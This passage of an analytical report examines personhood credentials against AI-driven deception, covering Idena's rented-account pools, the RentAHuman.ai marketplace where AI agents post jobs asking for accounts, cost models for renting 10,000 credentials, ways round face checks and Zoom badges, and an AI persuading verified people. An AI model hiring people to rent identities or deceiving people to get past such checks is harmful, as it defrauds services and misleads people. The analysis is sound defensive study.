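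Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. They searched the public transaction records by hand for signs that one party held many members' keys. These signs included batches of accounts joining or leaving a pool at the same time or one after another, and members sending the operator everything they had earned, including money from before they joined. With minor exceptions, every pool showed all the signs. Payments between pools also showed that some had the same owner, which reduced the count to 23 separate entities.

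In May 2022, those 23 entities controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. Three of them controlled 19% of the accounts. The network had peaked at 15,778 accounts a few weeks earlier, so 40% would have been about 6,000.

The estimate depends on inferring that an operator who holds someone's key is exploiting them, when the operator may instead be managing the account for a fee with their informed consent. The study argues that exploitation is more likely because it found no advertising for such a service and no members complaining about bad treatment, and because the pools grew suddenly in countries where courts offer little help. This argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The evidence is strongest for the pools whose operators admitted to paying their members, which held about 14% of all accounts. The true share may also exceed 40%, because the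 researchers didn't check for shared keys in another 84 pools of 15 to 100 accounts each, which together held a further 21.5% of the network.

Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman held its tokens. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate an embarrassing failure, although a crisis helped justify the new design Idena later adopted.

The study also shows how hard it is to help people in such a pool. Idena put warnings on the puzzle screens to tell members what was happening, but the pools kept growing. Few members left with their money. One operator complained of theft after a member apparently got the keys and emptied the account. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the children had been paid or thought it was a game.

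Idena survived partly because it gave each pool only one vote. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of all accounts but only 2.4% of the votes. A forum that accepts personhood credentials couldn't copy this rule, because it couldn't tell from its members' codes who was paying the members, and an operator would have no reason to declare his pool.

The 40% figure doesn't apply directly to World ID or a government credential, because Idena paid people for having an account, which a government wouldn't, and it was small enough for a few dozen operators to dominate. But Idena also retested every member at least every three weeks, making it stricter on this point than any of the three schemes in use or proposed today, and operators still ended up with a large part of the network. Renting people became attractive because the network had made buying accounts so difficult.

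### AI agents that hire people

Idena's operators had to recruit members, explain the task and pay them. AI agents may be able to take over that work. In February 2026, a marketplace called RentAHuman.ai opened with the stated purpose of letting AI agents hire people. Within two weeks it claimed 539,000 registered workers.

Mehta and Deshkumar collected the 303 job listings that were public on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software. A person may have been behind any of them, but one account posted 20 listings, usually less than half a minute apart, which suggests automation. The median price was $25 per worker.

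The researchers found eight listings that asked for accounts, which is close to renting a person's identity. One offered $12 to $15 for each new Gmail and Google Voice account, had room for up to 100 workers and attracted 87 applications. Another offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. None of the study's six categories of abuse involves a personhood credential, but an agent that can post these jobs could also post one asking for a credential.

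However, few deals seem to have gone through. The study gives the share of places filled as 0.8% in one passage, but its count of 295 out of 12,049 works out to 2.4%. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did the task and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. The marketplace shows that many people are willing to do such work and that software can send them requests, but not that agents can run a credential farm.

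Workers also can't tell whether a human or an AI is hiring them. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that came through a software channel. Someone who would refuse to rent a credential to an AI might rent to one without knowing it.

Screening listings might help. Seven simple rules, such as looking for requests to create accounts, would have flagged 51 of the listings the researchers considered abusive and only one harmless listing. But the researchers wrote the rules after reading the listings, and a careful poster could reword a request to avoid detection.

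### What would 10,000 accounts cost?

Suppose an attacker wants *N* accounts on a forum. The forum allows *k* accounts per credential and accepts *m* issuers, and each recruit has a credential from every one of them. The number of people he needs is

*N* / (*k* × *m*)

rounded up. For 10,000 accounts, he needs 10,000 people if *k* and *m* are both 1. If the forum allows three accounts per credential and accepts four issuers, he needs only 834.

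The table multiplies these numbers by three assumed monthly rents. The lowest is close to the Russian wage for half an hour's work in the Idena study, the highest equals the median price on RentAHuman.ai, and the middle is a guess. The model assumes one rent covers all of a person's credentials and leaves out the cost of recruiting and managing people.

| Assumed rent per person per month | 10,000 people (*k* = 1, *m* = 1) | 834 people (*k* = 3, *m* = 4) |
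|---|---|---|
| $1 | $10,000, or $1.00 per account | $834, or $0.08 per account |
| $5 | $50,000, or $5.00 per account | $4,170, or $0.42 per account |
| $25 | $250,000, or $25.00 per account | $20,850, or $2.09 per account |

If an account earns the attacker *v* dollars a month and a person costs *r*, he makes a profit when

*r* < *k* × *m* × *v*

Suppose each account earns him $3 a month through spam or fake reviews. At a rent of $5, he loses $20,000 a month under the strict limit but makes about $25,800 under the looser one. The extra accounts that give Mira some privacy, and the bounded credentials that give her a choice of issuer, also lower his cost per account.

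If people charge for each credential separately, four credentials cost four times as much as one, so the price per account is *r*/*k* however many issuers the forum accepts. Recruits would probably charge something for each extra credential, but less than for the first, because somebody who has already agreed to rent out one has less reason to refuse a second.

Bans raise the attacker's costs considerably. If the forum catches 20% of his accounts each month, he has to replace 2,000, and the people behind the banned accounts can't open new ones. He therefore needs 2,000 new recruits every month under the strict limit, or about 167 under the looser one. Without credentials, he would only have to register another 2,000 accounts. This is probably the best argument that personhood credentials are useful even when people rent them out.

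But the attacker can spread the rent over many services, because each recruit can open accounts at the shop, a dating site and a review site, each with a different code. If the attacker uses ten equally profitable services, the rent per account falls by 90%. Unlinkability protects his recruits just as it protects Mira, since the services can't compare codes to discover that they have the same 834 people as customers.

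Porcelli argues that people who rent out their tokens at least give up visits they could have made themselves. In his ideal design, which allows one appearance per site in each period, a renter who sells that appearance can't use the site until the next period. This would matter to someone who values the site, but an attacker will look for people who have never heard of it. They give up nothing on that site, and the attacker can leave them free to use their credentials everywhere they do want an account.

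The price of renting a credential also depends on how much its holder needs the money. The Idena study reports such low wages in some countries that an attacker might pay very little there. A forum could accept credentials only from issuers in richer countries, but that would exclude millions of honest people because other people in their countries might rent theirs out.

### Expiry and limits on use

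The simplest defence is to make credentials expire. If Mira sells hers, the buyer can use it only until the next renewal, when the issuer will check Mira again. A shorter lifetime lowers the price a buyer will pay. Expiry does less to prevent rental, because Mira will keep renewing as long as she finds it worthwhile.

Frequent renewal burdens everybody else. If World made its 18 million Orb-verified users return once a year, Orbs would handle about 49,000 visits a day. At 200 visits per device per day, World would need about 250 Orbs in constant use, all located where users need them. With monthly renewal, it would need about 3,000. People who live far from an Orb or can't take time off work would be the first to lose their credentials.

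Letting people renew from home would spare them the journey but bring back the weaknesses of remote checks.

Van Deventer asked whether limiting each credential to, say, two uses an hour and ten a day would help. A single service can easily enforce such a limit because it recognises the holder's code. For a limit across all services, either somebody would have to count Mira's uses everywhere, which unlinkability is meant to prevent, or her phone would have to count them, and she could tamper with the phone. Even if the limit worked, 10,000 rented credentials would allow 100,000 uses a day.

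### Checking the face again

Face Auth addresses the problem more directly because it checks whether the enrolled person is present. It should stop most buyers and thieves, because their faces won't match. World has also built it into its Deep Face product, which lets someone on a call ask the other person to confirm that they are real. The person being asked needs an Orb-verified World ID, according to Biometric Update.

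Someone who rents out their credential can still pass a face check. If an operator pays Mira to look at her phone whenever a check is required, Face Auth will correctly confirm that she is present, but it won't show whether she wrote the message or even read it.

The check makes renting more expensive, but perhaps not by much. If it takes 30 seconds and a recruit earns $2.18 an hour, the median Russian wage in the Idena study, each check costs the operator about 1.8 cents. If the forum checks every account once a day, he pays about 55 cents per account per month, which still leaves a profit on an account that earns $3. Each honest user would also spend 15 minutes a month on checks for that one forum.

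Checks at unpredictable times would make an operator's work harder, because his recruits would have to be awake and near their phones. But a check would also interrupt Mira at dinner, and she might lose access to her account if she missed it.

The attacker may also be able to fool the camera. World's own white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, concedes that a user's phone isn't inherently trustworthy, so nobody can be certain that it runs the right software or that the camera input is genuine. According to Biometric Update's article on stolen identities, criminals already use software that imitates a camera to get past live video checks. An Orb is harder to fool, but few people would visit one every time they wanted to post.

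Repeated checks also require somebody to keep a picture of Mira's face. Face Auth keeps the Orb's pictures on her own phone, which is much safer than a central database. The vendor's description, quoted by Forrester, calls Orb verification "a one-time process". That is true of the Orb scan, but Mira has to have her face checked again whenever a service asks for Face Auth.

### Locking the key to a phone

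An issuer can require Mira's phone to keep her secret in a protected chip that never releases it. She then can't send a copy to a buyer, and a thief who gets into her backups won't find the secret there. This is a strong defence against large-scale theft, because a criminal would need to take or control each phone instead of stealing a file.

To sell her credential, Mira would have to hand over the phone as well. At an assumed $50 per phone, 10,000 purchased credentials would cost the attacker an extra $500,000. He would pay nothing extra if he rented, because his recruits could use their own phones. As another limit, Onofri points out that a software agent may control a credential on a genuine device. An agent that controls Mira's phone can request a proof from it without obtaining the secret.

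World ID 4.0 weakens this lock, because Mira can attach a key on a buyer's phone to her account. If World allowed only one device, she could easily lose her account if that device broke. A strict rule would also exclude people who share a phone with their family or own an older one without a suitable chip.

### Letting the seller take it back

If a seller can return to the issuer at any time and cancel the credential she sold, a buyer has little reason to pay much for it. She could take it back the next day and sell it again. Idena's locked funds had a similar effect.

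Easy recovery also helps people who never meant to give up their credentials. A theft victim, or someone who has left a controlling partner, could prove her identity at the issuer's office and cut off the other person's access.

But a rental market can adjust to this, as Idena's did. An operator who pays recruits a little every week doesn't lose much if one leaves. With recovery, attackers have to rely on willing people instead of stolen or purchased credentials. This is better for victims, but attackers still get their accounts.

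Recovery also requires more stored data, for the same reasons as replacing a lost phone. To know which credential to cancel, the issuer must keep either a link between Mira and her entry on the list or enough of her iris code to find the entry again. If it also wants to stop banned users from getting a fresh start by reporting a theft, it or its partners must store data that lets them restore the old secret.

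### Punishing people who rent out their credentials

An issuer could threaten to exclude for life anyone who rents out their credential. Suppose Mira earns $5 a month ($60 a year) by renting out hers, and losing it permanently would cost her $500. The threat outweighs the rent only if the issuer catches more than 12% of people who do this each year. If she hardly uses the credential and would lose only $50, the threat doesn't deter her even if the issuer is certain to catch her by the end of the year. The threat is therefore weakest against people who hardly use their credentials, who are also the most willing to rent them out.

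The issuer can't catch people who rent out their credentials, because unlinkability prevents it from knowing whose credential was behind a fraudulent account. The forum can ban the account's code, but the holder can still rent the credential to attackers elsewhere. A lifelong penalty across all services would require a tool for tracing codes back to people, perhaps with a court's permission. A government could then demand to use that tool against a dissident.

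The issuer would also have to distinguish people who rent out their credentials from victims. If an attacker secretly controls Mira's phone, the forum's records look the same as if she had rented him her credential. The Egyptian children in the Idena pool could hardly have understood what they were agreeing to. Excluding such people for life would punish them for someone else's fraud, and a person without another iris or passport to register with might have no way to start again.

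Issuers could make renting or selling credentials less tempting by not paying people to hold them. Idena's rewards funded its pools, and World's tokens gave people a reason to buy accounts before many websites accepted them. Without such payments, an operator would have to use the accounts to make enough money to cover the rent. This would remove the easiest source of profit, but credentials would still become more valuable to attackers as more services accepted them.

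## How much would bodily checks slow AI-driven deception?

An attacker must pay to rent credentials, but what he can do with them depends on how often a service checks that a human is present. A service may rely on one bodily check at enrolment. It may also require a check, such as a face match on a phone, each time the holder uses the credential. Or a law may require the holder to be present for a particular act, such as signing a deed in front of a notary.

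Suppose enrolment takes 10 minutes, a face check 20 seconds and an appointment with a notary 15 minutes.

| What the service requires | Human time for 1,000 actions | Human time for 1 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| One check at enrolment | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| A 20-second check for each action | 5.6 hours | About 5,600 hours |
| A 15-minute appointment for each action | 250 hours | 250,000 hours |

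Once Mira has enrolled, she can let a program take a million actions without spending any more time on it. If each action needs a 20-second check, a million of them would take her nearly three years of full-time work, and a million appointments would take 125 years.

Twenty seconds per action is a serious obstacle for an attacker working alone, but he can hire people to share the work at little expense. If 100 recruits split a thousand checks between them, each spends just over three minutes, and at the Russian wage from the Idena study the attacker pays them about $12 in total.

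A check at enrolment takes the least time and still lets a service count people. An attacker needs 1,000 people to cast 1,000 votes on a forum that allows one vote per person, but only one person to send 1,000 messages if the forum doesn't limit messages per account. A one-time check therefore works best against deception that needs many accounts, and the service still has to limit what each account can do.

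An appointment also brings in a second person. A notary normally has to establish who the signer is, and can refuse to go on if she seems confused or frightened. A face match can't replace that judgment. In England, a will generally needs two witnesses present when the person signs. Many American states now let notaries work by video, which saves a trip but could let an impostor pose as the signer using a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice).

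### What existing systems ask for

Most existing systems check a person's body at enrolment and leave any later check to the service. Two newer World products go beyond ordinary sign-up. World ID for Zoom checks people on video calls, and AgentKit connects an AI agent to its owner's World ID.

| System | When a human has to take part | What software can do before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood credential (Adler and colleagues' proposal) | At enrolment and at any renewal or re-authentication | Run every account opened with the credential |
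| World ID, Orb level | At the scan, and again if a service asks for Face Auth | Run every account opened with the credential |
| Mobile driver's licence | Shortly before the phone shares data, with a PIN or biometric | Run the account that the licence helped to open |
| World ID for Zoom | At a face match, every 24 hours by default | Possibly use a Zoom account that still has its badge |
| AgentKit | At the Orb scan, and when registering the agent | Send requests up to each site's limit |

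The mobile licence comes closest to a check at every use, but only when Mira shares the licence itself. A forum would probably ask for it once, at sign-up. None of these systems requires anyone to appear in person for a particular act after enrolment, so a law or a company's own rules would have to add that requirement.

### Millions of comments under other people's names

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

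Most of the fake comments came from two sources. A 19-year-old student in California used software and made-up names to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Broadband for America, an industry group on the opposing side, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments, about 49 cents each. Investigators never identified who sent another 1.6 million in favour of net neutrality.

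The industry campaign hired companies to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Instead, the companies made up responses and submitted them under real consumers' names without asking them. One copied names from a data breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though she reported that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

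If the FCC had accepted only one comment per personhood credential, the student could have submitted one comment instead of 7.7 million. He used a program and had not recruited other people to get credentials for him, so a check at enrolment would have been enough to stop him.

The industry campaign could have paid people for the use of their credentials. At an assumed $5 each, 8.5 million people would have cost $42.5 million, ten times what the campaign spent. Its actual budget would have paid for 840,000 people. Added to the roughly 4 million comments that weren't fake, their comments would have made up about 17% of the total, compared with the 39% that the campaign actually supplied. According to the internal documents that Arbel describes, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover", and 840,000 comments might have been enough for that.

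A personhood credential wouldn't have protected the people whose names the companies used either. It shows that a commenter is one distinct person but doesn't verify their name, so a recruit could have used a neighbour's. To prevent this, the FCC would have had to require proof of identity, such as the signed name on a mobile driver's licence, which would have ended anonymous commenting.

The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security (2021), that the fraud was discovered because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. Limiting comments per person has an advantage over looking for repeated phrases because it doesn't depend on how the comments read.

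### Do agencies count comments?

*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm over fake comments "over-wrought" and says it is based on a misunderstanding of the process. An agency should consider the facts and arguments in comments, not count them as votes, so a million copies of one argument add nothing to it. If officials followed this principle, fake comments would mostly waste their time.

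In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that people inside the agency thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Other things may have mattered too. The consultant behind the email campaign said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

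The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy. Its chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%. He denies using AI in this campaign, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The agency wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to check. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the message sent in their name.

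Three out of five is alarming, but five replies are too few to tell us how many of the 20,000 emails were false. People whose names had been misused may also have been more likely to answer. Credentials would have handled this case well, because CiviClick's supporters could each have proved they were real and willing when sending the email, and any email without that proof would have failed the check. The agency is now considering a secure portal for comments, which could do much the same if it verifies each sender. It would still need a separate way to check whether senders live in the area.

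California has since passed SB 1159, a law on AI and public participation. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the law prohibits people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. It allows people to use AI agents for their own participation if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

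That amounts to a limit per person, but the law doesn't give agencies a way to count people. An agency needs to know whether Mira has sent one comment or a thousand. The law lets it use tools that detect AI-made material, but finding such material doesn't show that she exceeded the limit, because she may lawfully have AI write her comment.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, records objections from two campaign groups. The First Amendment Coalition feared that officials would have to question people to find out who had used AI. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people may comment at local meetings under an alias. A personhood credential would partly answer this second objection, since it can limit each person to one comment without revealing their name. But an agency that rejected comments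 without a credential would exclude everyone who couldn't or wouldn't get one.

A credential also would not limit how much work each comment creates. The committee's analysis describes Objector, a British service that uses AI to write objections to planning applications in minutes. If a thousand real neighbours each sent a long objection, the planning office would not have time to read them, even though every one would be valid.

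### Would a badge have stopped the Arup fraud?

The net-neutrality fakes relied on large numbers, but a single convincing impersonation can also do a lot of damage. In the 2024 Arup fraud, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) after a video call with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and colleagues.

World now uses the case to promote World ID for Zoom. Torpey describes its "3-way match", which compares the face photo the Orb took at enrolment, a live selfie on the user's phone and frames from the Zoom video. If all three match, everyone sees a badge on that person's video.

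Suppose a fraudster uses software to swap his face for that of Arup's finance chief. The Zoom frames show the finance chief, but the fraudster's selfie and Orb picture show his own face, so he doesn't get a badge. Faking the selfie too wouldn't be enough, because he would still need the finance chief's signed Orb picture, which is on the finance chief's phone. Beating this check is much harder than what the Arup criminals did. The check should also remain effective as fakes improve, more so than searching the video for signs of AI, because a fraudster with a more realistic fake still lacks the Orb picture.

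Zoom (2026) claims only that the badge shows a participant is human and matches their enrolment. Roberts, writing in Nusca's Fortune newsletter, goes further and says it shows participants are who they claim to be. But the Orb doesn't ask for a name, so a fraudster could get a badge with his own face and then call himself the finance chief. An employee who knows the real finance chief would notice, but a new employee or a customer might not.

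The Arup employee would also have had to treat a missing badge as a reason to stop. Criminals can arrange the call themselves, on a Zoom account without World ID or on another service, and say that the badge isn't working. Zoom offers a waiting room that admits only people who pass the check, but a company can enforce this only in meetings it hosts. The protection therefore depends on a company rule against sending money after a call without verified participants, and on employees following it even when someone who looks like their boss is rushing them.

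Torpey reports that one check keeps the badge active on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and that employers can extend this to 30 days. Suppose Mira has 100 calls in a month with 20 working days. At 20 seconds per check, verifying her for every call would take 33 minutes over the month. Verifying her once a day would take less than seven minutes, and verifying her once a month would take 20 seconds.

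The longer setting saves her half an hour but is close to checking her only once, at enrolment. If somebody took over her Zoom account a week later, the badge might still appear unless the software kept comparing the video with her stored picture. Zoom's product lets participants request another check during a call, and anyone about to approve a large payment should request one.

A company could get much of this protection without an Orb. The employee could call the finance chief back on a number he already had, and the bank could require a second employee to approve the transfer. These rules also work against fake emails and cloned voices on the phone. World ID may be more useful when the people on a call have had no earlier contact, though a badge without a name is also least informative then. The Next Web (2026) seems right to consider the check suitable for specific high-value calls but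 not for routine meetings.

### One scan for any number of agents

World ID for Zoom tries to establish that Mira is on the call, while AgentKit lets her delegate her credential to software that acts in her absence. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans* describes agents that shop, make reservations and use websites for a person whose World ID they can show.

In the set-up described by Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, Mira verifies herself at an Orb only once. She then registers the address of a digital wallet in a public list called AgentBook. When her agent visits a website, it uses the wallet to show that a verified human is behind it.

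An agent that makes one request a second makes 86,400 a day. AgentKit doesn't require Mira to look at any of them, so slowing the agent down depends on the limits that websites set. Exa, a search service for AI agents, counts free use per person, so all of Mira's agents share one allowance, whether she runs two or a thousand. This stops someone from using a thousand wallets to collect free trials, and honest users don't have to do anything more after enrolment.

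Exa uses AgentBook to look up the code that identifies a person. If other services get the same code from the same list, they could compare records and see which services one person's agents have used. Mira would then lose the privacy that a separate pseudonym for each service is meant to give her.

World's product chief compared AgentKit to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity's AgentKit verifies humans in AI commerce*. The comparison is limited, because a power of attorney normally names the person who gave it and sets out what the representative may do. The AgentKit badge shows that some unique human is behind an agent. A shop that loses money can block that human but can't use the badge to find them.

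If GitHub had required AgentKit, it could have blocked every agent belonging to MJ Rathbun's operator after the attack on Shambaugh, though AgentKit wouldn't have prevented the attack itself.

Other companies are adopting delegation. Okta, which sells login systems to businesses, was putting a feature called Human Principal into beta in April 2026, and Shopify was testing AgentKit, according to Biometric Update. World also demonstrated a selfie check for authorising agents. The check adds little if Mira takes one selfie and the agent then works for a month. Requiring a selfie before each purchase above $500 would involve her when a mistake would be expensive, though she might still approve a purchase without reading the details.

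### When a verified person does what the AI wants

The Arup employee was a real person authorized to make the transfers. If the bank had asked him for a personhood credential and a face match, he would have passed. He meant to approve the transfers because somebody had deceived him.

An AI could get around bodily checks by persuading real people instead of opening many fake accounts. For example, it could persuade one maintainer of a software project to accept a harmful change, without having to pose as 500 maintainers. It could also send 10,000 people arguments for signing a petition, tailored to their worries. If 1% of them signed, the petition would gain valid signatures from 100 different people. All of them would pass a check of their faces or credentials, even if the arguments were dishonest.

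People with valid credentials can also pass on deceptive content. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a fake audio recording from 2023 in which a Slovak candidate seemed to boast about rigging an election. It spread widely in the days before the vote, and everyone who shared it could have held a valid credential. The candidate lost, though that doesn't show that the recording decided the result.

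Credentials can help limit how many strangers an AI reaches. If a messaging service lets each person start 20 new conversations a day, an AI with one credential needs 500 days to contact 10,000 people, or one day if it rents 500 credentials. This limit would rarely bother most people, though it would inconvenience recruiters and charities. It would not reduce persuasion in conversations that users start themselves, such as with an AI assistant they already trust.

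### What Tinder and concert tours have shown

None of the published results from these deployments shows how much deception they prevent. Tinder's chief product officer, Mark Van Ryswyk, gave the most specific figure at World's launch event in April 2026. He said verification had typically taken users half an hour and now took two minutes with World's system, Biometric Update reports. This figure is a company's claim about its own product, and it measures convenience rather than deception.

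Tinder's figure also shows that services want faster checks. A dating site doesn't want honest people to give up halfway through signing up, so a vendor sells it a quicker one. If one person could open 1,000 accounts, the change would cut the time from 500 hours to 33. World would reply that one person can't, because the Orb recognises people who return. Attackers would then be limited by how many people they could find rather than by how long each account takes. That may be a good exchange, but Tinder's figure doesn't test it.

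After trying World ID in Japan, Tinder announced that it would bring it to the United States, where users who pass the iris check get a badge on their profile, according to Cyber Magazine's *World ID to verify humans on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign*. When few people have the badge, its absence is little warning of a scammer. Suppose 2% of accounts belong to scammers, none of whom have a badge. If 5% of honest users have one, scammers make up 2.1% of the accounts without a badge. If 90% of honest users have one, that share rises to 17%, which makes a missing badge a useful warning. Axios reports that World has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up, so the 5% case is more realistic for now.

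A scammer could still pass the check and use AI to talk to 200 matches at once. To measure the effect, Tinder would need to compare reported fraud in similar places with and without World ID, and count the money people lost as well as the number of fake profiles.

Ticket sales should suit a per-person limit better because touts use bots to buy in bulk. World's Concert Kit is meant to reserve tickets for people rather than bots. World previewed it in Guatemala in late 2025, and it was planned for upcoming tours by 30 Seconds to Mars and by Bruno Mars and Anderson .Paak. At launch, World's description of the tool did not show that it helped more fans get tickets at the original price.

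Limiting each verified person to four tickets would stop a lone tout with a bot, but for a popular concert, a tout could still make a large profit by recruiting people to buy for him. He would need 250 recruits to get 1,000 tickets. If he made $100 on each ticket, each recruit's purchases would earn him $400, so he could pay the recruit $25 and keep $375.

A check at the door would make ticket touting much harder, because the person who bought the ticket would have to come to the concert. The audience has to come anyway, so the check would take each person only a few extra seconds. However, a fan who fell ill couldn't just give her ticket to a friend, so the venue would need a way to allow honest transfers without helping touts.

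### Who pays for the brake?

Supporters of personhood credentials, such as Adler and colleagues, see them as a way to limit deception as the need for human labour once did. If every account needs a different person, an attacker can't multiply his influence just by buying more computing time. This requirement would have stopped the student in the net-neutrality case, while an honest commenter would only have had to enrol once.

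Critics expect honest people to bear most of the burden. If checks had been required, Broadband for America could have hired recruits to pass them, while people without the right document or a nearby Orb would have been unable to comment. Companies that sell credentials also have reasons to make checks quick and infrequent, as Tinder's claim and Zoom's 30-day badge suggest.

Each side is right about a different kind of check. A limit per person puts little burden on honest users once they have enrolled, because most of them want only one vote or one free trial, while an attacker has to find another human for each extra one. Repeated checks can take far more time from honest users than from the attacker. Suppose a forum has a million honest accounts and 1,000 fake ones, and requires a 20-second check of each account every day. Honest users spend about 5,600 hours a day on the checks. The attacker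 needs 5.6 hours of work, which costs about $12 at the Russian wage. If honest users' time is worth $10 an hour, they lose about $56,000 a day.

The forum would do better to limit accounts per person and then ask for a fresh check only when an action could cause serious harm. Let *q* be the share of such actions that are fraudulent, *e* the share of those frauds that the check stops, *L* the average loss and *c* the cost of one check. The check is worthwhile if

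*q* × *e* × *L* > *c*

A check that takes 20 seconds of an employee's time costs about 17 cents at $30 an hour. Suppose one in 100,000 million-dollar payments is fraudulent and a fresh check would stop half of those frauds. Each check would then save $5 on average, about 30 times its cost. Now suppose one forum post in 100 is deceptive and does 10 cents' worth of harm, and a check would again stop half of them. Each check would save a twentieth of a cent, much less than it costs. The cost *c* also has to include enrolment, the loss of privacy and the trouble for people who fail by mistake, so enrolling a company's whole staff at an Orb to protect two payments a year would not be worthwhile.

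By this test, a fresh check makes sense for a large payment to a new account, a change to a supplier's bank details, the release of a new version of software that millions of people install, or a request to replace the keys to a lost credential. Any one person rarely does these things, and a mistake is expensive or hard to reverse. For the sale of a house or the signing of a will, the slower meeting with a human witness is still worth having, because the witness can ask whether the person understands the document. Comments, reviews, polls and free trials need a limit per person but not a fresh check.

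The check also has to concern the act itself. If Mira's phone asks only for her face, a program could tell her that it was a routine login and use the result to approve a payment. Her phone should show her the recipient and the amount, and include

hash(recipient, amount, time)

in the proof it sends to the bank. The bank can compute the same hash and reject a proof made for any other payment. Mira still has to read the screen, which she is more likely to do if she sees such a request twice a month than if she sees fifty a day.
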